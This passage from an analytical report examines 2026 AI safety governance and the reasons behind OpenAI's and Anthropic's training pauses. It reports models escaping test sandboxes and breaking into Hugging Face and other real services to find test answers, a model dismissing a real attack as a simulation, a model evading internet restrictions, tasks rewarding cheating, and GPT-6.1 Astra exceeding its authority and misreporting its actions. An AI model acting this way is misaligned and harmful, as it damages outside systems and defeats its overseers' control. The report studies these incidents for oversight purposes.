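- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not break into other systems
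- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will check them too
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems

The outside audit could make the biggest difference, because it might let an outsider examine the developer's controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or method of testing. A developer could meet its commitment by inviting a demanding team to spend months with its engineers, or by hiring a firm to read its policies for a week, and the public might never see the report in either case. The auditor would also check only whether the controls work as the company intends, not whether they are strict enough.

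*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord has no penalties, and its text contains only a suggestion that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices, so it might act against a developer that falsely claimed to have had an audit, but probably not against one that openly withdrew from the accord. David Sacks's idea that directors' insurance could help enforce the accord depends on insurers deciding to use it.

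The accord also does little about competition. It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and includes no commitment to delay a model. The signatories promised to meet and develop common standards, which could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful if the standards were demanding. It is unclear whether they have held those meetings or which auditors they have chosen, so there is no good evidence yet that the accord has changed a safety practice.

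### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

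李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the most detailed account of SAFA's functions. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and define what developers' existing promises require. It would also accredit auditors, which could stop developers from using a friendly or unqualified auditor to meet the accord's audit requirement. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or who would have to join. They did not expect it to cover Meta or many developers of openly available models at first.

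Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. SAFA would be weaker than this comparison suggests. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises its work. A private body created by three developers could not force a fourth developer to join, or stop one of the three from leaving when a rule became expensive.

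The planners turned to a private body partly because the government would not act. According to the same Chinese account, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected, then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

Another country could provide some of the missing enforcement. Piper Alderman reports that on 10 November Australia announced plans for a regulator that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, with significant penalties for noncompliance. If the regulator accepted SAFA's tests as evidence, a developer that refused them would risk fines or the loss of its Australian sales. The government has not yet published a bill, and Australia is a small part of most developers' business.

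### Embedded evaluators and a joint slowdown

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each developer, that developers coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate too. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes his promise to give them "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

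An evaluator with an employee's access could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. For example, if managers cut a test from three weeks to one because a rival was about to release a model, the evaluator could read the messages about that decision. Such access would raise p, the chance that an outsider detects a bad practice, more than any other voluntary measure developers have offered.

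The effect on L, the loss an outsider can impose, depends on what evaluators may do with their findings. Managers have a reason to listen if evaluators can publish the findings, tell a regulator or warn customers. Evaluators who can report only to the company are in much the same position as a worried employee. Evaluators may also come to depend on the developer for access and income. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, but it pays them itself and moves them to other plants after some years so they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

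Few organisations could do the work. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to the research group METR's "monopoly on trust" and argues that nothing will survive without legislation. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release. This would add another source of expertise, much as INPO uses staff from other operators. But a developer could learn a competitor's secrets or exaggerate a fault to delay the competitor's model.

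By thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* had also asked for a collective slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call, but Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. If Meta continued at full speed, each of the others would have a reason to abandon an agreement to slow down before Meta caught up or got ahead.

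A joint slowdown also needs something to measure. Nathan Lambert, a speaker on *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers pacing to a complete pause. Developers could agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model, and outsiders might check this from records of chips and electricity. But a developer could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by finding better training methods. The embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice this, if the developers agreed in advance that it counted as breaking the deal.

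## What lay behind the developers' main safety decisions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or stopped some training in 2026 without waiting for a joint slowdown. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Each decision has a date and a published explanation, so they are a useful test of outside influence. If insurers, customers, unions or trade bodies have much influence over safety at these companies, these decisions should show some sign of it.

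### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial of how much they would help someone gave ambiguous results. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and argued that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors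 are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

The pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the previous policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it turned its earlier promise to protect against theft by government hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry.

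Without the pledge to pause, outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to. An employee or a journalist could have compared a risky release with that pledge. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, which gives them more information about the danger, but Anthropic can report a high risk and continue anyway.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that some tasks were deliberately impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found flaws in its systems and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, apparently looking for answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two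 weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them one by one as it made each one safer. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

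The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a test that costs $1 million to run would cost another $200,000 to monitor.

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. The earliest break-in was in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the environment was real,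 then concluded that it was a simulation.

Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It announced these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's investigation. The post also describes precautions that the July incidents cannot explain, because Anthropic took them months earlier. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, after finding many tasks that rewarded models for cheating, and started a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

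Other developers' models also broke into real systems. KTVU lists a break-in by Meta's Muse, which Meta disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed those on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

### OpenAI's decisions in September

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, but initially limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to people defending computer systems.

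OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also gives reasons to trust the new model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which sabotage software that other programs depend on. A developer's own results may therefore not fully show how safe its model is.

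On 20 September another OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause a likely serious breach unless they could rule it out within 30 minutes. If that rule applied, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

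OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

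During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its work on safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, which made it less likely to stop and ask permission. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

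### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him attributing the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and saying that no incident caused it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

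Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus. A false statement there could have legal consequences, which makes it more likely that Anthropic did delay something.

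### Outsiders in the public record

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Company's stated reason | Insurer, customer, union, trade body or professional norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | Unclear thresholds, the political climate, and safeguards that need joint action | None |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible cyber abilities | None named, though OpenAI cites a published safety framework |
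| Review from 23 July, halt announced 31 August | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training | Break-ins by its own models | A staff letter, but not as a reason for the halt |
| 1 September | OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cyber functions | Astra reached "Critical" in OpenAI's framework | Industry norms of published frameworks and staged release |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training again | A research model got round its internet restrictions | None |
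| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Researchers' concerns, but no union or collective demand |
| In the prospectus of 26 October, announced 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard of security and alignment | None |

Neither company named an insurer, a customer, a union or a trade body as a reason for any of these decisions, but staff are mentioned in accounts of two of them. Anthropic's August post mentions the staff letter on pacing AI development, but gives the break-ins as the reason for its halt. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. The researchers seem to have raised these concerns as part of their jobs, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they threatened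 to resign or stop work. Managers may simply have trusted the advice of their own safety team.

The industry norm of publishing safety policies is more likely to have influenced the restrictions on Astra. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since followed. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it was following a rule in the framework it had first published in 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have had no such rule. But the British government was also asking developers for safety policies in 2023, and OpenAI might have restricted a model as good at hacking as Astra without any written rule. OpenAI can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic rewrote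 its own in February.

Trade bodies appear mostly to have responded to the year's events. After the Hugging Face break-in, the chipmaker Nvidia led more than 100 organisations in forming the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop security standards for AI agents. Neither developer credits the alliance with any of these decisions.

### Incidents and regulation

The incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's halt. The companies acted soon afterwards, gave the incidents as their reason, and mostly changed the systems that had failed. For example, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research computers, and Anthropic asked outside evaluators to check that their test environments were sealed.

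But incidents affected decisions only once people discovered them. Anthropic did nothing about its April break-in until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That disclosure was the clearest outside cause of any of these decisions, though OpenAI had not asked Anthropic to do anything. Incidents can also influence developers through the people they harm or frighten. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations could sue or cancel contracts, so OpenAI's managers may have been thinking about them when they decided to pause.

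Fear of regulation may also have contributed. OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, although an official said it had no duty to do so. It announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives met President Trump in Washington. The meeting may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but the model's poor test results would have given OpenAI a reason to shelve it anyway. The published letter from Congress to Anthropic cites the company's post of 31 August, so the letter came too late to cause the halt that the post describes.

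Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation less well. In November Amodei asked for compulsory testing and for regulators with the power to block training. A company slowing down mainly to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for so much of it, though it might prefer rules it had helped to write.

California and New York have also passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that ignores its own framework may therefore risk legal trouble as well as bad publicity, which could give OpenAI's framework more force than it had in 2023.

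### The share sales

In August both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This could have made them more careful, since another break-in could frighten investors and lower the share price. It could also have made them hurry, because investors want new products and growing sales. A share sale could therefore explain either a pause or a fast release, and its timing is weak evidence of which effect was stronger.

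Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay is no clearer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors who had read the prospectus also knew about the delay already.

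Anthropic had already raised $81 billion, so the share sale cannot have prompted the announcement as a threat from investors might have. But the newly listed company had many new shareholders to reassure, and Amodei could present the delay to them as evidence of good management.

### Leaders' beliefs and competition

The leaders of both companies say they acted because they thought the risks were serious. Sam Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company’s momentum", in a remark quoted by Forkast. Such statements are easy to make, but some of the decisions were expensive. Amodei's delay is the best evidence that the belief was sincere, because Anthropic knew of no recent incident that required it.

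However, in February the same leaders removed the pledge to pause. They believed that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would take the lead and the world would be less safe. A company that believes AI is dangerous may therefore pause or keep going, depending on what it expects its competitors to do.

Competition explains the February decision better than any other cause, and Anthropic openly said so. It probably also limited how far the later pauses went. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would give up about half of it in a six-week delay, and one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Either would lose much less ground in a two-week pause.

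Both companies also kept selling their products. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work during its first pause. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, the month it should have started pretraining its next model. METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a six-week delay would still bring far more progress than the year before.

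Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks a private company should not make that decision alone. The events of February support this objection. If competition can lead a developer to drop a safety promise, it can also lead one to lower the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

### Why missing evidence proves little

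Insurers and customers do not appear in the public record of these decisions, which makes it less likely that they influenced them, but perhaps only slightly. Insurers do not publish what they ask a developer before insuring it, and most large contracts are secret. If a bank told OpenAI in July that it would cancel its contract after another break-in, nobody outside the two companies would know.

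Finding no public trace of an influence is stronger evidence against it if the influence was likely to become public. Suppose there was a 30% chance that an insurer influenced one of these decisions, and a 10% chance that such influence would become public. Finding no trace of it should lower the estimate only to about 28%. Unions would find it much harder to hide a campaign, because they have to recruit members and usually want publicity. If a union's influence had an 80% chance of becoming public, finding no trace should lower the same 30% to about 8%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that unions did not cause these pauses, but weak evidence about insurers.

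If OpenAI's contracts are secret, outsiders can't see a customer's influence on any of the company's decisions, so looking at seven decisions instead of one helps less than it might seem to.

Developers may also act before anyone makes a demand. After the break-in, OpenAI's managers could have expected customers to ask harder questions about security and tightened their systems in advance. Customers would then have influenced the decision without asking for anything. Amodei describes a similar process in hiring. He asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise such practices mainly to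 fit in at Anthropic. Amodei names no company or decision, so his account shows how developers could be influenced without a visible demand, but it isn't evidence that this affected these pauses.

Companies also choose which influences to mention. Anthropic publicly credited business customers with the change in its data-retention rules, which made the company look responsive. If an insurer forced it to stop training, it would have less reason to say so. The dispute over Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is well documented partly because a lawsuit put the government's memo and emails before a judge.

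Even the decisions themselves can take months to become public. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios took this as a sign that OpenAI had become the more cautious of the two. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and described the freeze it had imposed in April.
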